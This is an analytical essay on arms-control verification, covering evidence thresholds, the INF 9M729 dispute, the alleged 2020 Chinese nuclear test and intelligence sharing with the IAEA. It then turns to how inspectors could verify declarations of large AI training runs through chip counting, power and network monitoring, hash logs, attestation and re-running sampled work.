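Evidence of a violation varies in strength, but the usual vocabulary hides this. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, objects to "detection-talk" because it suggests that a violation is either caught or missed. In 1990, for example, American sources worried that the missile inventory Moscow had declared under the INF Treaty did not match the CIA's production records. The mismatch might have meant hidden missiles or a bad CIA estimate. O'Neill also points out that a government could "detect" every violation by always declaring one, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

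His rule for deciding whether to accuse weighs the probability of cheating, P, against the value of each outcome. In a simplified version, a correct decision costs nothing, a false accusation costs F, and a missed violation costs M. The government should then accuse if

P > F ÷ (F + M)

If a false accusation would wreck a valuable treaty (F = 9) and a missed violation would do modest harm (M = 3), the threshold for accusing is 75%. If the two values are swapped, it is 25%. Two officials who both put the chance of cheating at 50% can therefore disagree about whether to accuse without either having misread the evidence.

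### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

In the 1970s, the United States called a treaty adequately verifiable if it was highly confident that it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. Officials in the Reagan administration thought this standard was too lax. They believed that the Soviet Union would also commit violations of no military importance, and that the United States would suffer politically if Moscow seemed to break treaties at will. Their standard of "effective" verification covered those smaller violations too.

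In theory, an inspector is much more likely to detect a large violation than a small one. Suppose the inspector has a 3% chance each year of spotting any one hidden missile. The chance of finding at least one is 95% if the host hides 100 missiles, but 14% if it hides five. To reach 95% for five missiles, the inspector would need a 45% chance of spotting each one, fifteen times as high. That would probably require far more intrusive inspections, which the host may have good reason to refuse.

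The Congressional Research Service nevertheless found the two standards quite similar in practice, especially when officials defended a treaty before the Senate. Its example is Paul Nitze, a veteran negotiator who testified for the INF Treaty in 1988. He claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force for any length of time without the United States seeing some sign of it. A Carter official could have made the same claim about SALT II.

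The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, a paper from the Reagan years, describes "effective" verification as the more stringent test and associates it with on-site inspection. The INF Treaty provided for on-site inspections, but those also required a Soviet government willing to admit inspectors, so the new American standard doesn't fully explain them.

The claim that the two standards differed little holds for testimony on new treaties but not for findings under existing ones. According to Krass, the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations rated Soviet compliance with the SALT agreements as excellent, and the Reagan administration emphatically rejected that assessment on the same evidence. In a 1985 report to Congress quoted by O'Neill, Reagan demanded strict compliance with every provision and said he would "not accept anything less". Under that standard, an underground test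 of 160 kilotons justified a public charge, even though the 10 kilotons over the limit made no military difference.

Krass thought that the argument was about military doctrine. People who believed that small changes in two huge arsenals did not matter could tolerate small uncertainties, but people who saw value in even a slight advantage, or the appearance of one, could not. States also accepted weaker verification when they were less suspicious of each other. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no verification provisions, and Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading it.

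Reagan officials also wanted verification to leave as little ambiguity as possible. O'Neill shows that this can be the wrong goal, because a better system also deters cheating. In an invented example, an old system raises an alarm about 60% of cheats and 10% of compliant states, and the inspector thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is cheating. An alarm raises that to 72%. A new system raises an alarm about 90% of cheats and only 5% of compliant states. The rival knows this and is less tempted to cheat, so the inspector's initial estimate falls to 5%, and an alarm raises it to only 49%. Alarms are much rarer under the new system, but each one leaves the inspector less sure whether the rival cheated.

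### What the consultative commissions could settle

The 1972 agreements created the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials discussed compliance in private and resolved several early disputes. After American satellites photographed new Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design, the Soviets explained that the silos were for launch control, and later observation supported this. The Soviets complained that the Americans had put shelters over Minuteman silos during construction, and the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller. In 1976 the Soviets admitted that they were late in dismantling some old launchers, and then caught up.

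In each case the host could easily explain itself or change its behaviour, and the other side could check the result from space. Neither was true of the SS-25 dispute, because Moscow would have had to give up a missile and Washington would have had to reveal the limits of its receivers. The commission had no judge and took no majority votes, so it could record an agreement but not impose one. Krass wrote that once a government formally alleges a violation, the matter is beyond such a commission's competence and belongs to diplomats or even soldiers.

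New START had a similar body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which met twice in the treaty's first eleven months. It could settle practical matters, such as how many launches the telemetry exchange would cover each year, but it did not resolve a Russian complaint about submarine launch tubes and B-52 bombers that the United States had converted and no longer counted. Russia said it could not confirm that the conversions were irreversible. The commission also could not make either side attend. Russia called off a session planned for Cairo in late November 2022, and in January 2023 the United States found Russia in noncompliance for refusing to meet and refusing inspections.

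### When a refusal is evidence

A host that refuses to answer a question, open a building or decode a signal gives the inspector some information, but how much depends on what innocent hosts would do. Imagine 1,000 states, of which 100 are cheating. Cheats hide their data 90% of the time. The rules are vague and data are valuable, so compliant states hide theirs 50% of the time. Then 90 cheats and 450 compliant states hide data, and the chance that a state hiding its data is a cheat is

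90 ÷ (90 + 450) = 17%

Now suppose that a treaty clearly requires disclosure and protects legitimate secrets, so that only 5% of compliant states still hide data. The 90 cheats are then among only 135 states that hide something, so the chance that a state hiding data is cheating is 67%. All these numbers are invented.

| | Cheats that hide | Compliant states that hide | Chance of cheating if a state hides | Chance if it discloses |
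|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rule | 90% | 50% | 17% | 2% |
| Clear rule | 90% | 5% | 67% | 1% |
| Clear rule, cheats adapt | 20% | 5% | 31% | 9% |

The jump from 17% to 67% is a good argument for rules like START I's ban on encryption. Under that ban, encrypting a signal was unusual enough to be useful evidence. SALT II let each side encrypt much of its data, so encryption alone was weak evidence.

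As the last row shows, the simple calculation ignores a cheat's knowledge of how the inspector reasons. If hiding data has become suspicious, the cheat will disclose harmless data and do the forbidden work elsewhere, which makes openness less reassuring.

The calculation also covers only one refusal. In the vague case, each refusal is 1.8 times as likely from a cheat as from a compliant state. An inspector who applied that ratio ten times, once for each of ten refusals, would raise the estimated probability of cheating from 10% to over 97%. That would be a bad mistake if all ten had the same cause, because the refusals after the first might add almost no evidence. Iraq, for example, obstructed visits to one sensitive place after another because Saddam Hussein feared for his safety.

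Nobody knows the real rates either, because arms control has had few proven cheats and there is no reliable list of innocent states that refused. The starting figure of 10% is also a political judgment, and the result depends heavily on it. If it were 40%, hiding under the vague rule would raise the probability of cheating to 55%.

### The 9M729 and an accusation without public proof

In the cases discussed so far, the host country held the secret information, but in the dispute that ended the INF Treaty, the accuser held much of the evidence and published little of it.

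The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. The United States raised a suspected violation with Russia in 2013 and made it public in July 2014, in the State Department's annual compliance report. There it stated that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile, but it did not name the missile or say where and when the tests took place. Russia denied the charge and complained that it did not know which missile the United States meant.

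More details came out slowly. The State Department's 2017 report listed the kinds of information the department had given Moscow privately, including the companies that built the missile and the coordinates of the tests, but did not publish the information itself. In late 2017 a White House official publicly identified the missile as the 9M729. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, gave the fullest explanation on 30 November 2018, about six weeks after President Trump announced that he would leave the treaty.

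Coats's argument relied on an exception that let a country test a cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land at any range if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. He said that Russia had flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Either kind of test could look legal by itself, but together they would show that a missile with a forbidden range could be fired from a mobile launcher, though only if the same type of missile flew in both series. The United States did not publish the tracking data that would have let outsiders check this.

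NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the finding in December 2018. Their endorsement carried some weight because European governments had good reason to want the treaty to survive, although they relied heavily on American intelligence. The charge was also more credible because it first came from the Obama administration, which wanted to save the treaty and had little reason to invent a violation.

On 23 January 2019, Russia's defence ministry showed foreign military attachés and journalists near Moscow what it said were the launcher and launch canister of the 9M729 missile. A Russian general said the missile's maximum range was 480 km, slightly less than that of its predecessor, the 9M728, because it carried a heavier warhead. The United States and its main allies did not attend, and the US government said a static display could not show how far a missile flies.

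That objection was sound. Suppose a cruise missile burns 1 kg of fuel every 4 km. A 480 km range would require 120 kg of fuel, and a tank holding 500 kg would allow 2,000 km. Nobody could tell from outside a closed canister which tank was inside. Measuring the tank would have been a better test, but inspectors would still have needed to know that the missile on show was the one Russia had deployed.

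Russia also made charges, including that launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling the matter, and the United States withdrew on 2 August 2019. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, told Reuters that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and a Ukrainian military source said one had flown more than 1,200 km. Ukraine is not a neutral source, because it is at war with Russia, but if the figure is right, the range given at the exhibition was false.

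The end of the treaty also freed the accuser, the United States, from its limits. DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that American missiles in the range the treaty had banned were close to deployment.

### Did China test a weapon in June 2020?

In the same speech, DiNanno accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a cavity, and that the Chinese army had tried to hide its tests because it knew they violated China's commitments. He also spoke of preparations for tests "in the hundreds of tons". The published text of the speech includes no evidence for these claims.

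*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had directly accused China of violating the test-ban treaty for the first time. A 2019 American report said that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018" but did not conclude that China had violated the treaty. Both countries have signed the treaty, but neither has ratified it.

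Robert Floyd, head of the CTBTO, which runs the treaty's monitoring network, replied the same day. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, quotes him as saying the network had detected nothing "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" on the date of the alleged test.

The United States released more details on 17 February, when Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the event's time as 09:18 GMT and its magnitude as 2.75. A station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site, recorded the signal. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes Yeaw saying he saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". Six days later in Geneva he called it "a probable explosion", according to AP's *US sheds light on its allegation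 of Chinese nuclear test*. He based that judgment on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, and said the signals did not look like typical mining blasts.

Floyd then confirmed that the network had recorded "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at that time (CTBTO, 2026). The network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and these events were far smaller, so the data alone could not establish their cause. His two statements are compatible, because the first was about events that looked like a nuclear test and these were too weak to classify. But anyone who read only the first statement could easily have concluded that the instruments had recorded nothing. ARY News' *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests* reports that Yeaw responded with scorn and told Floyd to "reassess priorities".

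#### What the seismic signal can support

NORSAR, the Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, examined the signal independently. Compressional waves were strong relative to shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station. NORSAR noted that an earthquake can look the same in those conditions, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

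Yeaw described one explosion, while the CTBTO gave approximate positions for two events. The positions were nearly 60 km apart, and both were well south-east of the area where China used to test. But positions based on so little data can be far off, and NORSAR's location estimate was also imprecise.

JIIA cites a NORSAR estimate of 3 to 15 tonnes for the yield. That fits an explosion packed tightly in rock. If China had muffled it, the true yield would have been larger. The factor of 70 from the American Sterling test applies to salt. In a 2012 report that Liang cites, the US National Academies expected only 20 to 40 in hard rock like that at Lop Nur. Multiplying gives

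in salt: 210 to 1,050 tonnes
in hard rock: 60 to 600 tonnes

The signal is therefore equally compatible with a muffled nuclear test of a few hundred tonnes, a few tonnes of ordinary explosive, and a small earthquake. Analysts can calculate a yield from the signal if they assume that China built a cavity, but the signal does not show that there was one.

Small events are also common in the region. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June with a method that searches for waveforms resembling those of known past events. He found 30 events in the wider area. Twelve were on 22 June, a day for which the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin listed only one. Twenty of the 30 occurred within the same nine hours of the day, which he takes as a hint of mining and other industry. The detections were automatic, and no analyst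 has checked them. Kitov does not judge whether the alleged test took place. But if a dozen small events in a day is normal, finding one on a particular date is weak evidence of a test unless its location and waveform are unusual.

*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, found no conclusive evidence in satellite images that the test did or did not take place.

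The American case probably includes more than the seismic record. A seismogram can't show why the Chinese army hid a test or what yields it was planning. If DiNanno's statements on those points are well founded, they must rest on other intelligence, such as intercepted messages or informants, which the United States has not shown. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, an analysis by the Polish research institute PISM, notes that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation.

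#### China's denial

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for new American tests. Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, and DiNanno referred to that announcement immediately before accusing China. This gives the United States a motive to exaggerate but does not show that it did.

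The German research institute SWP (2026) concedes that the seismic evidence is inconclusive. It still advises Berlin to take a possible violation seriously, partly because China has offered no convincing explanation and has ignored calls for more openness. Yeaw similarly complained that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its Nevada site.

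These refusals resemble the vague-rule case. China has long been secretive about its nuclear forces, and it might refuse to discuss Lop Nur whether or not it had tested there. Silence would be more informative if the test ban treaty were in force, because members could request an on-site inspection, but the treaty still needs nine ratifications. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) points out that even then, a government seeking an inspection would have to persuade 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council, perhaps by showing them sensitive evidence. If it failed, it might have to pay for the preparations and temporarily lose the right to make further requests.

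The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* reports that the group's Daryl Kimball has suggested starting with technical talks on voluntary measures to detect very small tests. The United States has meanwhile worked on its own detection methods. Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment* describes a chemical explosion in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September 2026, intended to improve the detection of muffled nuclear tests. Better models might narrow the range of possible yields for the 2020 event, but they can't make up for the lack of a second clear recording, since only one station picked up the signal clearly.

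### Giving secret intelligence to an international agency

An accuser that publishes its proof risks losing the source, a problem known as the disclosure dilemma. The accuser could instead show its evidence to a trusted agency. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, argues that an agency that can keep secrets can examine the material and act on it without circulating it.

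Carnegie and Carson test their argument mainly on the IAEA. Until the early 1990s, the agency relied mostly on what states declared, and it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. After the Gulf War exposed that programme in 1991, the agency became more willing to receive intelligence and better at protecting it. Carnegie and Carson collected data on intelligence disclosures to the agency and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after protection improved, states shared more intelligence and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. In a later book they extended the argument to war-crimes tribunals and to trade and investment disputes.

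The result is plausible, but the timing makes it hard to isolate the effect of secrecy. The Cold War ended in the same years, and the shock of Iraq gave governments a strong new reason to share what they knew. Either could have increased sharing even if the agency had not changed how it handled secrets.

The North Korean case shows how inspectors can combine a state's intelligence with evidence of their own. In 1992 the IAEA's samples suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the director general, Hans Blix, showed the agency's board American satellite photographs of two sites that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste. Inspectors could use the photographs to decide where to look, and the samples gave them grounds for suspicion that did not depend on American intelligence. Despite this evidence, North Korea refused access to the sites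 and announced in March that it would leave the NPT.

The arrangement is harder on the accused state. In 2008 the agency questioned Iran about documents, supplied by member states, that seemed to describe work on a warhead. It reported that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and was not authorised to give Iran copies. Iran called the documents forgeries, as a guilty state also would, but it would have needed the originals to prove this even if it was true. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that governments with good intelligence services also gain influence by choosing what to pass on, and may report a rival's violation but not a friend's.

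An agency can reduce the problems that secret intelligence causes by using it to decide where to look and basing its finding on what its own inspectors measure there. This is much harder when the evidence concerns a past event that left nothing to sample, or when the host keeps inspectors out. Intelligence shown to the test ban's Executive Council is also unlikely to stay secret for long, because 51 governments would see it.

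### Who decides how much doubt is acceptable

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues, in her history of nuclear verification, that monitoring technology alone never determines what counts as adequate verification. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, summarises her argument using the test-ban debates. Opponents of a ban assumed that a cheat could easily find the right rock, dig a cavity and contain the gases, and they treated any possibility of a hidden test as reason enough to reject one. Supporters stressed how difficult this would be and what a cheat would suffer if caught. Both sides made technical claims, but science could not settle how much risk to accept, either in that debate or in the 1963 dispute over whether to have three inspections or seven.

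Gallagher's argument is consistent with O'Neill's rule, in which the threshold depends on how much a government values the treaty and how much it fears a violation. The argument also helps explain why the Reagan administration could condemn a SALT record that earlier administrations had praised.

Technical evidence still sets limits, as Daley notes, because no government can change an instrument's detection threshold or false-alarm rate by decree. Evidence can also change political positions. The corrected yield estimates for Kazakhstan helped the 150-kiloton treaty win Senate approval in 1990. Better relations with Moscow also helped, but senators would have found the treaty harder to support if the corrected estimates had still shown 300-kiloton tests.

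In the Chinese case, the military stakes depend partly on the explosive yield, which outsiders have not measured. According to the National Academies report that Liang cites, tests below 100 tonnes could help with safety and simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 tonnes and one kiloton could help a country develop improved designs. The yields calculated for a muffled explosion in hard rock range from 60 to 600 tonnes, so they fall on both sides of the 100-tonne threshold. Governments can disagree about how much a 60-tonne test would matter, but they would need better data to know whether the event was a test of that size, a larger test or an earthquake.

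## Verifying declarations about AI training and computing

Daley builds his essay on the kind of agreement in which the United States and China would tell each other in advance about every large AI training run. This would restrict the two states less than a cap would, because both could keep developing AI and would only have to warn each other. Daley thinks the bargain is plausible if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A state that did expect this would lose its advantage by warning its rival.

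Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, by running it on huge amounts of data. Engineers measure this work, called compute, in arithmetic operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that an agreement can set its threshold as a total number of operations or as a processing speed, and that it must specify which types of chip it covers. A total suits this case better, because a host could stay under a speed limit by training for longer.

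Take an invented threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run at the threshold then needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

A cluster of 20,000 chips would take 145 days, and one of 100,000 chips would take 29.

### What the inspector has to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divide the task into four checks. Applied to this agreement, they are:

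1. The host carried out the declared runs as it described them.
2. The declared runs obey the rules. Here that mainly concerns their size, but a stricter treaty might also require safety tests.
3. The chips the inspector knows about are doing no large undeclared work.
4. The host has no hidden clusters.

Checks 1 and 2 test whether the declaration is correct, and checks 3 and 4 test whether it is complete, the same two things inspectors test in uranium declarations. A cheat will choose the kind of violation least likely to be caught, so if three of the checks would each catch a violation 99% of the time and the fourth only 20% of the time, the cheat has an 80% chance of escaping.

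Outsiders can see a data centre's buildings and power lines, but only the host has the weights, the training data, the code and the records of what each chip did. Some of this would be useless without explanation. An inspector given the weights without the code that arranges them into a model would have only a long list of numbers, much like an analyst with unlabelled missile telemetry.

A list of data centres is less sensitive than the weights, though an enemy could use it to choose targets. Baker noted in a 2023 study of nuclear verification that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

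### Counting chips

The simplest method is to send inspectors into the data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes international teams that count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. The teams could start almost immediately. Counting chips does not reveal what they compute, which is the method's main limitation but also a reason for a host to accept it.

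Scher and Thiergart would rather find undeclared chips by tracking them from the factory than by searching for secret buildings, because few factories can make these chips, while many small data centres can work together on one training run. The inspector would then draw up a balance like the one for uranium. If the host should have 2 million chips and inspectors can account for 1.98 million, the missing 20,000 are only 1% of the total. They may be broken or badly recorded, or they may be in a hidden cluster that could reach the threshold in 145 days.

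Chips sold before the agreement would be the hardest to trace. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped half a million units of a single model, the H100, in 2023 and 1.5 to 2 million in 2024.

A server could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,000 km away. Timings from several servers narrow the area. But a host that extracted the chip's private key could move the chip and leave a small device near the servers to answer in its place. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, published in March 2026, warns that current chips were not designed to withstand an attacker with a state's resources.

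### Power readings and network traffic

An inspector who has located the chips must still find out what they are being used for. A power meter measures a cluster's electricity use, which the inspector can compare with what the declared work should need. This comparison is imprecise because a chip can use different amounts of energy for the same number of operations. A host could run its declared work more efficiently than it admits and use the saved energy for undeclared work.

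Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the largest amount of hidden computation that power readings cannot rule out. In the worst case, based on measurements of Nvidia's A100 chip, it was 116% of the cluster's declared capacity. A schedule designed to keep energy use the same could hide at least 41%. The figure fell to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions they considered, which among other things let the inspector re-run the declared work under the conditions it had observed.

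In a cluster of 20,000 chips, a share of 0.41 is 8,200 chips, which could reach the threshold in just under a year. A share of 0.059 is 1,180 chips, which would need almost seven years. Power meters are therefore useful mainly when combined with re-running. The A100 is an old chip, and newer ones may give different figures.

Network traffic is more distinctive. Chips that train one model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights, while a chip that answers users' questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference by dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a slow one to the outside.

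If each update for a large model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and the outside connection carries one gigabit a second, sending one update would take over two hours, and a run with 100,000 updates would take 25 years. The same connection could carry some 40,000 pages of text a second. A single group training alone would take about 62 years to reach the threshold. Scher and Thiergart believe limiting the connection requires only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the host's code, though inspectors would need to be able to visit and monitor the chips. The host could still compress its updates or exchange them less often, so the limit would have to tighten as these methods improve.

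A network tap goes further and copies some of the data that pass between chips. The inspector could use it to see which programs and data a cluster is using, provided the traffic is unencrypted or the host shares the key. Baker and colleagues note that tapping all the traffic would require changes to some of the most advanced and closely guarded hardware in the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides have to trust. The inspector would still need to run further tests on the record to judge whether the host had complied.

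### A log the host cannot quietly rewrite

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep records for inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes his proposal as software built into the chip that periodically saves a snapshot of the weights and computes its hash, or digital fingerprint. The hash can go to a server that the inspector trusts, and the snapshot can stay with the host.

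Linking the hashes makes the log harder to change undetected. If each hash also covers the one before it, a host that alters snapshot 500 changes hash 500 and every later one, and these no longer match the inspector's copies. The host has to send the hashes during training, because a log delivered all at once at the end could have been invented and its links would still fit.

The hashes keep the weights secret, but their arrival times may show when a laboratory trains its models and how often its machines break down. The host can prevent this by sending a hash at fixed times whether or not the chips are busy. The log can't show whether a snapshot came from real training or whether other chips did unlogged work.

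### Chips that vouch for themselves

Attestation is meant to fill part of that gap. A chip with secure boot starts only if its basic software carries an approved signature. That software could then use a private key inside the chip to sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their encrypted data without showing each other the data.

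Some Nvidia chips already have both features. The UK AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot project with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The participants were cooperating, whereas a treaty would have to work against a state that had the chips in its own buildings for years.

Baker and colleagues conclude that attestation could give the clearest view of what a chip is doing but would be the hardest method to trust. They cite a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and 55 weaknesses in Intel and AMD security technologies that were revealed in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Harack, Trager and colleagues add in the University of Oxford report *Verification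 for International AI Governance* that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it.

A certificate also shows only that the chip did the work it describes, so a host could hide an embarrassing run by deleting its certificate or stopping the chip from issuing one. Baker and colleagues outline a design meant to prevent this, but it depends on a secure boot that the host can't switch off without being noticed.

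### Re-running a sample of the work

If the inspector doesn't trust the host's chips, it can repeat some of the work on its own. This requires a data centre that both sides trust. In the version that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspector supplies and operates the computers, and the host controls the room around them. The host blocks radio signals and searches people on the way out. A check would run roughly as follows:

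1. The host sends the inspector hashes during training.
2. The inspector picks segments of the log at random, after it has received their hashes.
3. For each segment, the host brings the starting snapshot, the data and the code into the enclosure, where the computers check them against the hashes.
4. The inspector's chips repeat the training from the starting snapshot and compare the result with the next snapshot in the log.
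5. Only a pass or a fail leaves the enclosure, much as with an information barrier for warheads.

The two results may not match exactly, because computers round numbers. A machine that keeps four digits and adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice gets 1,000, since each step rounds down. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 rounds up to 1,001. Thousands of chips working in parallel may add in a different order each time, so the parties have to agree how large a difference to accept.

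If 1% of the logged segments are false, and a re-run always exposes a false one, the chance that n random checks find at least one is

P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

This gives 63% for 100 checks and 95% for 300. These percentages hardly depend on how many segments the log contains, so using shorter segments reduces the checking work. If the host logs a threshold run as 10,000 segments, 300 of them make up 3% of the run, and checking them would take 1,000 trusted chips 87 days. With 100,000 segments, 300 checks would take nine days, but the host would have to store ten times as many snapshots.

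A re-run may not expose every false segment. Baker and colleagues warn that a host may be able to make up results that still pass, and that catching this takes additional tests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* accordingly rates the method as one that "requires R&D". It also reports Shavit's view that zero-knowledge proofs, which would avoid the need for a shared data centre, are too inefficient for training on this scale.

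### Why missing entries are harder to find than false ones

The inspector draws all 300 checks from the log. Suppose a host logs 10,000 segments accurately and leaves out 2,000 that belong to a secret run. The inspector could re-run all 10,000 logged segments and each would pass. The 95% figure applies only if the log is complete, and sampling from the log cannot establish that.

The inspector needs to know, from a source other than the log, how much work the chips could have done. In 90 days, a cluster of 20,000 chips can supply 43.2 million chip-hours. Suppose the host declares 30 million for training, 9 million for answering users and 3 million for repairs and idle time. That leaves 1.2 million unexplained, less than 2% of what a threshold run needs. Inspectors could re-run samples of the declared work and use power readings to confirm that chips declared idle were idle. This method, called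 compute accounting, looks manageable for a single cluster.

Verifying declarations is much harder for a whole country. Two million chips provide 4.3 billion chip-hours in 90 days, and a training run that reaches the threshold would use 1.6% of that. The inspector cannot expect errors at different sites to cancel out, because a cheating host would use the margin of error at every site. Even if the inspector could limit hidden work at each site to 5.9% of capacity, the figure Kimpson and colleagues calculated for their most favourable case, the hidden work could occupy 118,000 chips across the country. Together, those chips could reach the threshold in 25 days.

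That calculation assumes a host can spread one training run over many sites without losing much speed. If it can't, the margins stay separate and most of them are harmless. This is a good argument for limiting outside connections, which makes the margins harder to combine even if nobody can measure them precisely.

The parties could instead raise the threshold. The same 118,000 chips would need almost seven years to reach 10²⁸ operations. But as methods improve, developers can train increasingly capable models without reaching a high threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, then in three years a run of 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations will achieve what takes 10²⁶ today. Daley adds that a model can gain abilities by using more computing on each answer, without a new training run to declare. He therefore treats the threshold as a practical warning sign rather than a measure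 of what a model can do.

#### Hidden clusters and the people who build them

None of the devices above can monitor a cluster that the inspector doesn't know about. Satellites may spot a large data centre, but a host could put one underground or under water, or use many small ones. Baker and colleagues therefore rely partly on people to report secret training runs. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. If 100 people know about a secret run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is again 63%.

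With only 20 carefully chosen people, it is 18%, and a state that watches its employees closely could lower it further. AI systems that take over engineering work would also reduce the number of people who know. But whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so an agreement could use them while engineers develop other verification methods.

### How far the three main studies agree

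The reports from MIRI, RAND and Oxford consider similar tools but make different assumptions about what the tools have to withstand.

| | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | Strong political will, but a well-resourced state may try to cheat | A state is determined to hide violations | Training over many sites works well, algorithms improve fast, and rules cover even military and intelligence uses |
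| Scale covered | Possibly even fairly small data centres | Thousands of chips used for months | Small data centres as well as large ones |
| Main approach | Physical access now, secure hardware later | Six separate layers: one on the chip, two using outside devices, three using people | Chip features or network hardware, plus a neutral data centre |
| Readiness | Most methods need years of research | People-based methods could start soon; the technical layers can probably be circumvented for now | Rules for data centres are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort |

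All three expect an agreement to need the host's cooperation, and none claims that the full system exists. The Oxford report is the most optimistic, even though it makes the harshest assumptions. It suggests that devices outside the chip might take as little as several months to design, build and install. That may be true of a simple sensor, but it is harder to believe of taps that capture everything, because Baker and colleagues think these would require changes to advanced hardware.

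The reports also differ on the security features in today's chips. One of the two systems that Harack and colleagues propose uses Confidential Computing, which could spread quickly because leading chips already have it. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, and Harack and colleagues list resistance to very sophisticated attacks among the subjects that most need study. The feature therefore looks like a reasonable starting point but not a basis for a treaty between rivals.

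Later work has strengthened the case for caution. Baker and colleagues had proposed using power meters together with re-runs, and Baker's 2026 study with Kimpson and Graham shows how much the power meters depend on the re-runs. The MIRI report favoured chips that can run finished models but can't train new ones. In its 2026 summary, MIRI says that companies now sell chips specialised for running models, but that a determined state might be able to train on them anyway because their designers did not try to prevent it. MIRI also finds that AI systems' abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, which would be a problem for any treaty whose rules depend on test results.

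### Can better analysis make a host share less?

Inspectors could respond to these gaps by getting more out of the data they already have, perhaps with AI. Daley argues that this can backfire. A program that can find a secret training run in power and network records may also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. Combined with satellite pictures and news of the laboratory's hiring, the same records might show when its next model is due. The host must also consider what future programs could extract from data it hands over today.

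A host that is worried about spying shares less, which leaves the inspector with more doubt. The inspector then asks for more access, which makes the host more worried. Domestic opponents of the agreement can cite the same doubt to demand a stricter standard, which would require still more access.

In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis lowers both the minimum data the inspector needs and the maximum the host will share. If the inspector needs ten kinds of data and the host will share at most eight, no deal is possible. Better analysis might reduce the inspector's need to five. A deal then becomes possible if the host's limit drops to six, but not if it drops to three. Daley has shown that the second outcome could happen, but not that it is more likely than the first.

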